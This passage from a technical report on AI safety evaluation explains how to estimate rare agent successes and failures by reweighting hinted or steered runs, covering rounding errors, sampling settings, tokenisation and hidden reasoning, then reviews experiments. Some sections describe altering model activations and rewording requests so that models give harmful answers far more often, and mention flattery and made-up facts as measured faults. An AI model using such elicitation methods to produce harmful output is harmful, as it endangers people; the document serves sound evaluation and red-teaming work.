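The logarithm of the weight, ln w, is a sum with one term per token, so errors in the terms add up. Suppose every term is too high by 0.0005 nats, which makes each ratio 0.05% too high. After 20,000 tokens the total error is 10 nats, and the weight is about 22,000 times too large. An agent that succeeds once in a million runs would seem to succeed about once in 45.

Random errors in the recorded log probabilities partly cancel when summed over a run. If the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per token, their sum over 20,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √20,000, or about 2.8 nats. The typical weight is then about right, but the average weight is too high. An error of +2.8 nats multiplies a weight by 17 and an error of −2.8 nats divides it by 17, and the average of 17 and 1/17 is 8.5, not 1. If the errors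 are normally distributed, the average weight is about 55 times too high.

To keep the average weight within 10% of its true value over 20,000 tokens, a constant error in the recorded log probabilities must stay below about 0.000005 nats per token. Errors that are independent across tokens can have a standard deviation of up to about 0.003 nats.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Many agents' software applies a temperature to the model's next-token probabilities before sampling. It raises every probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below one makes likely tokens even more likely.

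Suppose an agent must choose between two files. At temperature 1, it opens the right one with probability 0.1 alone and 0.6 with a hint. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.012 and 0.69, so the correct weight for a hinted run that opens the right file is 0.012/0.69, or 0.018. If the software draws tokens at temperature 0.5 but reports probabilities at temperature 1, the evaluator will use 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Since 69% of the hinted runs open the right file, the estimated unaided rate is 0.115, more than nine times the true 0.012.

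Software may also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Suppose the unaided agent would open one of three files, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and only the last is the right one. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps only the first two, so the unaided agent can never open the right file. A hinted run that opens it should have a weight of zero, but probabilities that aren't adjusted for the cut-off give it a positive weight, which can make the estimate too high. A cut-off on the hinted agent can make the estimate too low by removing routes that the unaided agent uses.

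A cut-off also raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If it removes, on average, one percentage point more probability per token from the unaided agent than from the hinted one, ignoring the cut-off lowers ln w by about 10 nats per 1,000 tokens.

The evaluator therefore has to score both policies using the distributions that the software actually samples from. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists this among the problems that the software should solve, by reporting the distribution it sampled from. Using temperature 1 with no cut-off for both policies is easier, but the result then describes an agent with those settings, which a developer or an attacker may not use.

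If the unaided agent uses a top-p of 0.95, the evaluator can still draw the hinted runs without a cut-off and apply it only when computing p. This is valid but wasteful, because a run gets a weight of zero if even one of its tokens falls outside the cut-off. If each token has a 0.5% chance of falling outside, only about 0.7% of 1,000-token runs keep a positive weight.

### The same model in different software

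Even with identical settings, two calculations of the same probability can give different results. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains how this happens. A server running a language model processes a varying number of requests together, and its chips split up sums differently depending on that number. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is processing. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), He and Thinking Machines Lab identified this in 2025 as the main reason models give varying answers even at temperature zero. They also wrote batch-invariant kernels,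 which are low-level programs that give the same result however many requests the server combines.

The number format also affects accuracy. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and about 1.001 in FP16, another 16-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of four models, run on two chips and on four. Across five benchmarks, token probabilities fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16.

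Most measurements of these differences come from reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another rescores the same tokens to update the model. Researchers call the gap between the two sets of probabilities the training-inference mismatch. An evaluator who generates runs with one program and scores them with another has the same problem.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, had a small reasoning model answer competition mathematics problems, then recomputed the probabilities of its answers with training software. They used temperature 1 and no top-p so that the two sets of probabilities were comparable. The gap between the two probabilities for a whole answer grew with the answer's length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

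Li and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.001 nats per token when both programs used BF16, and about 0.02 when the generating program used an 8-bit format to save computation. In the 8-bit case, the total gap over a long answer reached 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,000 in probability, although no answer had more than 377 tokens. Independent errors of 0.02 nats per token would have added up to only about 0.4 nats, so much of the error must have been in the same direction from token to token.

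### Models that switch between experts

Rounding has a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the rest of the calculation.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared generation and training software on about 20 million tokens. Around 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer. When they recorded the selections during generation and made the training software repeat them, the average gap in token probabilities halved, to nearly that of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

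The table shows their results and the 8-bit case. The last column assumes that the same average gap would continue for 20,000 tokens.

| Comparison | Average gap per token (nats) | Total over 20,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model (Ma and colleagues) | 0.00064 | 13 |
| Mixture of experts (Ma and colleagues) | 0.0015 | 31 |
| Mixture of experts, same selections forced (Ma and colleagues) | 0.00075 | 15 |
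| Generation in an 8-bit format (Li and colleagues) | 0.02 | 400 |

These totals are large compared with what reweighting can tolerate. For a one-in-a-million event and runs of 20,000 tokens, hints stop being worthwhile when the divergence averages about 0.0007 nats per token. Even before the hint had any effect, the dense model's gap would nearly reach that limit, and the mixture-of-experts model's gap would exceed it. These figures compare programs that do the calculation in different ways, so generating and scoring with the same program should give smaller gaps.

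Forcing the same expert selections works in training because both programs process the same text. An evaluator can do the same to rescore a run with the hint still in the context, but not to compute p. Removing the hint would often change which experts the model selects, even without rounding differences, so forcing the hinted run's selections would leave part of the hint's influence in the calculation.

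Averages also hide a few very large errors. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rescored about 12 million tokens from each of two models. They measured the gap between each token's original and rescored log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the token's probability. The largest gap was 2.13 for the dense model. For the mixture-of-experts model it was 19.38, and about 1% of tokens had a gap above 1. Differences in routing explained only part of this, because the mixture-of-experts model still had larger errors than the dense one at positions where the two programs selected the same experts in every layer.

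How much a gap matters depends on how sure the model is. If P is the scoring program's probability for the token, the ratio of its probability to the generating program's is

P + (1 − P) × e^ε

A gap of 1 gives a ratio of 1.86 when P is 0.5, but only 1.002 when P is 0.999. The largest errors therefore occur at tokens to which the model assigns a moderate or low probability. In a successful hinted run, these include the decisions that the unaided agent would rarely have got right.

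In a mixture-of-experts model trained with reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues found that the average square of (1 − P) × e^ε was 22.9 over about 511,000 tokens. A single token with a ratio of about 3,400 could produce that average. If such a token occurred in a successful run, that run could dominate the evaluator's estimate.

### Which program should supply which probability

Suppose program A generates the hinted runs and records the probability of each token as it draws it. Program B then scores the same tokens without the hint. Weighting each run by B's probability divided by A's gives an unbiased estimate of how often the unaided agent would succeed if it ran on B, because A's recorded probabilities are by definition those of the proposal distribution. This remains true if A's probabilities shift with server load, for the same reason that recorded advice cancels, as long as the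 load doesn't depend on the tokens A is about to draw.

The success rate on B should be close to the rate on A. Qi and colleagues tested the same model in three number formats and got scores of 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% on one set of problems, and 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on another. Rounding can greatly change the probability of a particular run without much changing how often the model succeeds, at least when success is common.

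The disadvantage is extra variance. A is more likely to sample tokens that it gives a higher probability than B does, so B's scores for A's runs are lower on average than A's. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, B's scores are lower by about 0.0002 nats per token, or 4 nats over 20,000 tokens. The typical weight is then 55 times too small, and rare large weights offset this. The evaluator would need about 3,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

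The evaluator could instead have B score the runs both with and without the hint. Any error that affects both scores equally then cancels, which may remove much of the noise. However, A drew the tokens using its own probabilities with the hint, not B's. If B's errors in the two scores are unrelated, the estimate in this example is about 3,000 times too high, because the offset of 4 nats now raises the weights and their random variation adds another 4 nats.

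Making the two programs agree is safer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a generating program whose log-probabilities match those of the training software to the last bit. It uses the same model code and adds numbers in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. The paper reports that with ordinary software the average gap was small, but some tokens differed by about one nat.

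The evaluator should also save log-probabilities at full precision. In Yu and colleagues' data, about 4% of the dense model's tokens had a probability that rounded to exactly one in at least one program. Suppose 10,000 tokens in a run have a probability of 0.9995 without the hint and 0.9999 with it. Rounding all of these probabilities to one raises ln w by 0.0004 nats per token, or 4 nats in total, which makes the weight about 55 times too large.

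The model must not change between generation and scoring. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, each training update changed the log-probability of a whole answer by about 0.7 nats. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, warns that a server still holding an older version of the model can distort an evaluation without an error message. The system therefore checks which version answered each request.

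### Different tokens for the same text

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unlocking" as "un" and "locking", while the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, would produce "unlock" and "ing". If the evaluator saves only the text and splits it again for scoring, the resulting probabilities may be for tokens that the agent never wrote.

Saving the ID of each token solves this problem for the agent's own output. RadixArk's system does this over a whole conversation, so the training software receives exactly the tokens that the model generated. The evaluator doesn't need to add up the probabilities of the other ways to split the same text into tokens, because each token sequence counts as a separate run. Any other sequence that the agent can generate for the same text will appear in the sample at its own rate.

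Text from a human expert is different because no model sampled it token by token. The probability that the agent would write a given opening is the sum of the probabilities of every way to split it into tokens, and the tokeniser's usual split is only one of these. If the model splits 99.9% of words the usual way, the usual split of a 1,000-word opening accounts for only about 37% of the total probability. At 99% of words, it accounts for about 0.004%.

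Computing the full sum is rarely possible. If each of 100 words can be split into tokens in two ways, there are about 10^30 combinations, and the model's probability for each word depends on how the earlier words were split. But leaving out terms can only lower the sum, so an estimate based on a human-written opening is still a valid lower bound. The evaluator can raise this bound by adding the probabilities of a few other likely splits.

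Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so an opening that ends with a space can force the agent to continue from a token it would almost never write there. Its success rate from that point may then be unusually low. Ending the opening at a natural token boundary avoids the problem.

### Tokens the evaluator cannot see

The weight must include every token the agent samples, but some systems hide many of them, for instance by keeping the model's reasoning private or showing only a summary. Suppose the reasoning names the right file in 80% of hinted runs and 2% of unaided ones, and the agent then always opens the file it named. If the evaluator scores only the decision to open the file, given that reasoning, every run gets a weight of one. The estimated chance of opening the right file is then 80%, which is 40 times the true unaided rate of 2%.

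Long-running agents often replace old history with a summary. If the model writes the summary, the weight should include the probability ratios for the summary's tokens. The hint's information may remain in the summary after the scaffold has deleted the hint, for example as "the flaw is in the login file". The evaluator should leave this sentence in place when scoring later tokens, because the summary's ratios already account for how unlikely the unaided agent was to write it. If the weight omitted those ratios, the estimate would assume that the unaided agent had the hint's information.

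The same applies when an agent passes work to sub-agents, which are copies of the model or other models with their own contexts, so all their tokens count. But if the hint can reach a sub-agent only through what the main agent wrote, the ratios for that sub-agent's tokens are exactly one, and the evaluator can skip them.

Tool calls can also cause errors. Some software forces the model to follow a fixed format by ruling out every token that would break it. If the format allows only a quotation mark at some point, the quotation mark has a probability of 1 with or without the hint. Suppose its unconstrained probabilities are 0.3 without the hint and 0.9 with it. Using these gives a ratio of 1/3 instead of 1, and ten such tokens make the weight about 59,000 times too small.

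To reweight runs, an outside evaluator needs an interface that returns the probability of each token the hinted agent draws and can also score those same tokens in a context without the hint. Many systems could offer log-probabilities for newly generated text but not for existing text. A list of the most probable alternatives is a poor substitute, because the unaided agent may give the decisive token too low a probability for it to appear on the list. The list then gives only an upper limit on that token's probability.

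Repeated sampling can't supply the missing probabilities either. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears once in 10,000 draws on average, and the evaluator would need to estimate probabilities for thousands of tokens in every run. If an interface returns only text, the developer or someone else with access to the model's probabilities has to compute the weights.

### Tests of the whole calculation

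An evaluator can check for many of these errors by scoring runs that had no hint. The software records each token's probability during generation, and the scoring program then computes p for the same tokens. Since nobody helped the agent, ln w should be zero for every run. Plotting ln w against run length helps identify the cause, because steady errors grow in proportion to length, while the spread of independent errors grows with the square root of length.

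The evaluator should check each run's total error and its largest single-token errors, because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average over many runs. In one experiment in the 2026 paper on the zero-mismatch reference, average measures of divergence stayed near the error-free system's for the first 700 training steps, even though the model's performance had already begun to decline.

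The evaluator can also test for leftovers, such as a stray blank line, by adding the hint to the context of these unaided runs, removing it, and confirming that p is unchanged. The evaluator can check q by rescoring hinted runs with the hint in place. But neither check measures how accurately the program scores p for the unlikely tokens in hinted runs, where rounding errors tend to be largest.

The average weight provides another check, because w should average one over all hinted runs, including failures, if the hinted agent can produce everything that the unaided agent can. This check is of little use for long runs, because a few hundred weights will usually average far less than one even when every probability is exact. However, the weights for just the first 20 or 100 tokens of each run should also average one, as should the ratio at each single token. If single-token ratios have a standard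 deviation of 0.1, the evaluator needs about a million tokens, or 50 runs of 20,000, to measure their average to within 0.0001, which is precise enough to detect a steady error of 0.0005.

Checking that the weights average one would miss some serious mistakes, because any complete probability distribution in the numerator gives that average. The average would still look correct if the evaluator left the hint in the context, scored the wrong version of the model or ignored the hidden reasoning.

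An evaluator can expose these mistakes by choosing a task that the unaided agent completes fairly often, measuring its success rate over repeated runs without hints, and comparing that rate with the estimate from hinted runs. If the true rate is 20%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 runs, the number Højmark and colleagues used per task, and 2 percentage points with 400 runs.

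The test task should use the same scaffold as the hard task, a similar kind of hint, and runs of about the same length. In runs of 500 tokens, a steady error of 0.0005 nats per token raises the estimate by only 28%, and an evaluator could easily mistake that increase for chance. In runs of 20,000 tokens, the same error multiplies the estimate by 22,000.

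## Experiments on language models where the true probability is known

Researchers can check a reweighted estimate against the success rate of repeated unaided runs only if the agent completes the task fairly often. To test reweighting on rare events, they need events whose probability they can find another way. Most have used plain text generation, in which a language model writes a short passage without tools or an environment. The event may be a harmful answer, an insecure line of code or a single unusual word.

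### Random inputs

In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton made the input random instead of the output. They asked how often a small language model, given a random input, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The input determines the top-ranked token, so the importance weights involve only the probability of the input. They designed their proposals to find inputs that led to the target token.

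The experiments compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the chance of the event from the distribution's tail. Extrapolation can give an estimate even if the event never occurs in the sample, but it assumes that the fitted shape holds far beyond the data. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than plain repetition.

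### Harmful answers

When an agent repeats a fixed task, its input is the same every time, and the randomness comes from how it samples its own tokens. Angell and colleagues studied this randomness using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five models. A separate judge model rated each answer from 0 to 1, and answers rated at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table compares these samples with a single answer made by always choosing the most likely token.

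| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the proposal, they altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. Stronger alterations made these answers more frequent but less typical of the original model. They ran a batch with random settings on a tenth of the requests, then applied the cross-entropy criterion to the weighted harmful answers to choose the strength, mixing share and switching point for all requests. For every model, this proposal had a lower error than the alternatives they tried at other strengths.

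With 1,000 weighted answers per request, most estimates were close to those from the 10,000 plain answers. Angell and colleagues report that weighting cut the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20, so that 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, using 20 innocuous questions for each. Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain ones at every sample size, and the advantage was greater for the rarer fault.

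The reference values are less reliable, however, when harmful answers are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a plain sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the main comparison left out such requests. The remaining samples contain 1.58 harmful answers on average, so the reference is 58% too high. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one sample in ten contains a harmful answer, and the reference is then at least ten times too high, so a perfect weighted estimate would look like a severe underestimate. Leaving out these requests can also hide overestimates, because a weighted estimate that is far too high is dropped whenever the plain sample had no harmful answers. The results are therefore good evidence at rates of 1 in 1,000, where the reference is based on about ten harmful answers, but much weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000.

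Agreement between the two estimates also doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because the same judge rated both sets of answers. Suppose it wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, while the model gives a truly harmful answer once in 100,000. About 99% of the answers labeled harmful are then false alarms, and reweighting will accurately estimate how often the judge labels answers harmful rather than how often they are harmful. In agent tests, automatically checking whether the agent captured a flag should make this problem much smaller.

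Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They drew 200 plain answers to each of the riskiest rewordings and found harmful answers at about the predicted rates. The estimate of 5 in a trillion was too low to check by plain sampling, and a proposal that missed the model's usual way of giving a harmful answer could have produced an equally low number. The experiment also gives evaluators of agents a reason to keep the task's wording identical in hinted and unaided runs.

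### Reference values for one-in-a-billion events

Yang and colleagues wanted to test much rarer events, down to one in a billion. Measuring such a probability to within 10% by plain repetition would take about 100 billion outputs. So they chose events for which the model's next-token probabilities provide a shortcut.

In most of their tests, the event is that a particular token appears at least once in a passage of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To get the reference value, they let the unaltered model write a passage and looked up the probability it gave the target token at each position, whether or not it chose that token. They added these probabilities up, stopping if the token appeared. The average of this sum over many passages is exactly the probability of the event:

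μ = E_p[Σ p(target | text so far) × N(text so far)]

where N is 1 if the target has not yet appeared and 0 if it has. The formula works because the token can appear for the first time at only one position. Each term gives the chance that it does so at that position, and these chances add up to μ.

For example, if the model gives the target a probability of 2 in 10 billion at each of ten positions, the sum for that passage is 2 in a billion. The passage helps to measure μ even though the token never appeared. The same passages can be used to estimate μ for every other token in the vocabulary. From 1,024,000 passages for each model and length, Yang and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.74% for a token with a probability of 4 in a billion.

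That standard error can also be small when the reference value is far too low. Suppose a token has a 10% chance of appearing after a certain phrase and is much less likely elsewhere, and the model writes that phrase in one passage out of ten million. The phrase then adds 1 in 100 million to the token's true probability, more than twice the reference value of 4 in a billion. But a million passages would have a 90% chance of missing the phrase, and the standard error would still look small. Weighted estimates from altered models are based on very different passages, so close agreement with the reference makes such an error less likely.

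The other events were harder to measure. When three words all had to appear, the shortcut applied only to the last one, because the model first had to write the other two. This gave standard errors of 7% and 9% for the rarest combinations. For passages that a simple classifier rated as profane, the reference came from a plain count. The experiments covered 319 combinations of event, model and length, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

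### A proposal trained for each event

Yang and colleagues used a retrained copy of the model as the proposal. In each of 300 training steps, the copy wrote 128 passages. The training raised the probability of the target token throughout the passage and penalised the copy for drifting from the original's next-token probabilities. The penalty increased when the importance weights were too uneven. The copy concentrated on a few passages when the penalty was too small, and the estimates fell far below the true value, but the event stayed rare when the penalty was too large. After training, they froze the copy and used fresh passages for the estimates.

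They also had to decide how to measure error. The average squared relative error is a common choice, but it gives very little weight to underestimates. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate of ten times the true value has an error of 81. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million and a budget of 1,000 passages, plain repetition has an average squared relative error of 100,000, because a single hit gives an estimate 100,000 times too high. A method that always answers zero has an error of 1, so it would seem 100,000 times better. Yang and colleagues found a real case in which the token with the worst estimates, mostly far too low, showed the largest improvement over plain repetition.

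They therefore measured error in powers of ten and reported the error that 95% of repeated estimates stayed within. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The table shows how many GPT-2 Small passages each method needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column includes training the proposal. Each of the first two rows is an average over ten tokens.

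| Event | Probability | Plain passages | Weighted passages | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, within 50 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order, within 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
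| The same words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order, within 10 tokens | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |

Plain repetition needs about 3/μ passages to meet this standard, because with fewer the chance of seeing no event is above 5%. The weighted method needs far fewer passages, but it also requires training, which is worthwhile only for rare events. For the single tokens in the first two rows, plain repetition needed more than 800 times as much computing time as the weighted method, even at the strictest accuracy shown, where 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of about three.

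With only 128 weighted passages, the average error for GPT-2 Small tokens rarer than 1 in 10 million was 1.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 15. That is accurate enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to reliably tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100 million. A developer who only needs to know whether a risk is near a threshold might accept this error if the estimate is far enough from the threshold.

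Gemma-2 needed 1,445 passages, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. Word combinations were harder when the words could appear in any order, since the proposal then had to cover six orders instead of one. The three-word event in the table is about three times as common in any order as in the fixed order, yet the any-order version took more than three times as many weighted passages.

Yang and colleagues also trained one proposal to write the word "connect" and used it for events that it did not quite match. The error grew both when an event could also occur through other words and when it required additional words. The first case resembles a hint that describes only one of several routes to success. These tests were preliminary, with a single proposal and five events, but they show that missed routes can increase the error in a real language model.

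### Other ways to find the same events

The cross-entropy method did poorly when Yang and colleagues used it to build a proposal from scratch. In the version with importance weights, they retrained GPT-2 Small for 300 rounds on its most promising passages, then drew 64,000 new passages for each of three events. The event with a probability of about 1 in 1,600 appeared 64 times, only 1.6 times its normal rate, and the two rarer events appeared once each. Versions without weights, which searched for a change to the activations or to the final token scores, reduced the number of samples needed in some tests with ten-token passages but gave no measurable gain with fifty-token passages.

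Angell and colleagues had more success with the weighted criterion, probably because they gave it a much easier task. Their altered models already produced harmful answers, and the method only had to choose three settings. This suggests that an evaluator should use the criterion to refine hints that already work.

Yang and colleagues' variant of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which looks two tokens ahead, was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain repetition across ten tokens with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. This result doesn't show how well the full method, which uses a learned score, would work.

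Liu and colleagues' weighted-ensemble method needs no proposal, so it avoids the mismatch between two models. But the evaluator still needs a way to recognise a promising partial output.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes another alternative, a sampler that starts with a complete passage, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The sampler then accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours high-scoring passages. After many such steps, a calculation corrects for this preference and recovers the original probabilities.

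The paper applies this sampler to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. It estimates the probability that a 100-token continuation will be unusually hard to read according to a standard readability formula. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain continuations, the sampler reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than those continuations could. There are no independent reference values for the smallest probabilities, and doubling the number of steps changed some of those estimates by nearly 100%.

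Many of the least readable passages repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this nonsense a fairly high probability. An expert asked for a hint that would produce difficult text would probably suggest long words and long sentences. That hint could work every time and still miss repeated syllables, an important way for the model to produce unreadable text without a hint.

Yang and colleagues tested the sampler on five of their own events in ten-token passages. They let it evaluate 128,000 passages per event, which they counted as 1.38 times the computation needed to train their own proposal and draw 128 passages from it.

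| Reference value | Trained proposal | Rewriting sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 11.5 in a million | 7.5 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1.8 in a million | 2.4 in a million | 0 |
| 118 in a billion | 94 in a billion | 0 |
| 14 in a billion | 13 in a billion | 0 |

The sampler made the first event less than twice as common as usual and the second about six times as common, which was not enough to find the rarer ones. Yang and colleagues warn that the sampler can pass its standard convergence checks even when it has never found the event. However, they ran a competing method with one fixed schedule for all events, and more careful tuning might have improved that method's results.

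### Reweighting against extrapolation

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares reweighting with a modern form of extrapolation. In its main example, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B has to complete a line of code that compares two secret strings. The safe version always takes the same time. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information. Further training the model to write the safe version made this failure very rare.

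Their proposal reverses the effect of this training and then goes further in the same direction. If b is the model before the training and f is the model after it, the proposal with strength α is

log q_α(token) = log b(token) + α × [log b(token) − log f(token)] − a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the model before training. Suppose that there are two possible tokens, and that training lowered the probability of the unsafe one from 1% to 0.1%. Each further step multiplies the odds of the unsafe token by about ten, so its probability is 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

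To choose α, the method draws 128 outputs at each of several strengths and measures how far their distribution has moved from the original. It doesn't need to check which outputs are failures. In the main example this led to α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The method could then reweight those failures in the usual way or extrapolate from them.

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in α. The slope is the average response of the sampled failures' log-probabilities to a small change in α, so one batch is enough. If the slope were 2 nats per step, for instance, the failure rate at α = 0 would be 0.12 × e^(−9), or about 1 in 67,000. The result is sensitive to errors in the slope. A slope of 1.8 would give a rate about 2.5 times as high.

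Reichherzer and colleagues counted failures directly to get their reference values, which took hundreds of thousands of outputs for the rarest ones. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 checked outputs, plus unchecked outputs, which take less work.

The better estimate depended on how many forms the failure could take. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where all failures looked alike. For whole function bodies, failures took several forms, and the altered model did not always reproduce them. Reweighting was then sometimes off by a large factor, while extrapolation from a moderate strength avoided such large errors. An agent usually has many ways to complete a task, so its runs are more like the function bodies.

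Extrapolation still cannot safely replace reweighting. Reweighting is correct on average if the proposal has coverage, and its lower bounds need very few assumptions. Extrapolation assumes that the log of the failure rate follows a straight line, which is not guaranteed, and in the main example it had already begun to bend at somewhat higher strengths. If the two estimates disagree widely, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the proposal missed some routes or that the line is not straight.

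### From altered models to hinted agents

The proposals behind these results all changed the model or its token probabilities, whereas an expert's hint changes the context. The formula for the weights is the same, but a hint lacks the controls that made many of these proposals work. Yang and colleagues penalised every unnecessary change in the next-token probabilities, and Angell and colleagues could continuously adjust the strength of their alteration.

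An evaluator could add a similar control by combining the agent's token probabilities with and without the hint. With p for the unaided agent and q for the hinted one, the combined probability of a token would be proportional to

p(token)^(1−α) × q(token)^α

At α = 0 the agent acts alone, and at α = 1 it has the full hint. This would also allow the kind of extrapolation that Reichherzer and colleagues used, but the model would have to process two contexts for every token it writes.

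Output length is a larger gap between these experiments and long agent runs. Yang and colleagues' passages had at most 50 tokens. At that length, the unneeded 0.01 nats per token from the earlier example add up to 0.5 nats instead of 50, and multiply the required number of runs by only about 1.6. The method could therefore work very well on 50 tokens and still fail completely on a long agent run. The small rounding errors discussed in the previous section would also be hard to notice in such short passages.

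None of these experiments included an environment. Angell and colleagues used single questions, and the other studies used single passages or pieces of code. The environment's replies cancel in the mathematics, but an experiment with real tools would also test whether the evaluator had removed the hint from every later context, counted all the agent's tokens and applied the same limits to both kinds of run.

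Yang and colleagues' shortcut could provide reference values for such a test. Suppose an agent examines a project and then chooses which file to open first, and the evaluator wants the probability that it chooses a particular obscure file. The evaluator runs the agent without help, stops each run just before the agent names a file, and records the probability that it would name the obscure one. The average over a few hundred runs could measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 even if the agent never opens that file. The evaluator would then give the agent a hint that points to the file, reweight the runs in which the agent opens it first, and compare the resulting estimate with the average from the unaided runs.

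This would work only if the obscure name has a similar small probability in most unaided runs. If the agent would choose that file only after an idea that rarely occurs in its reasoning, a few hundred runs would probably miss the idea and the reference would be too low. The evaluator could check for this by running the agent with several different hints. If the weighted estimates from the hinted runs agree but are well above the reference, the unaided runs have probably missed an important route.

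## Experiments in which human experts steer agents

In its 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations, Google DeepMind used expert best-of-N to steer agents through tasks with real tools. The expert only chooses among actions the agent wrote, so we can calculate how much the help changed the probability of a run, although DeepMind's own formula does this incorrectly.

### A price for each choice

DeepMind's evaluators turned to expert best-of-N when an agent had failed both the whole task and some of its milestones. Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure:

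1. The agent writes N possible next messages from the same history.
2. A program sorts them by the probability that the model gives to the whole message, highest first.
3. The expert picks the first message on the list that they believe will make progress.
4. The scaffold carries out that message, and the process repeats until the run ends.

If the expert picks message number i, the help at that step costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

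| Position of the chosen message | Cost in bits | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 1/72 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

The formula comes from information theory. Identifying an item on a list takes about −log₂(P) bits, where P is the probability assigned to that item in advance. DeepMind set P to 1/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th message, so messages further down the list take more bits. These probabilities add up to one over an infinite list, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel.

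The evaluator estimates the unaided success rate by multiplying the probabilities for all the steps. If the expert picks messages 1, 3, 1 and 2, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288, which corresponds to about 8.2 bits.

Phuong hoped to plot the bits over time to predict when models that now fail an evaluation will pass it. For this, the score only has to fall steadily as models improve, even if it isn't a correct probability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts without an expert. It predicts benchmark scores from a model's release date, using the model's expected rating in human comparisons as an intermediate step. But a benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and a safety argument may depend on the probability of success at one very hard task.

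### Ten tasks with known success rates

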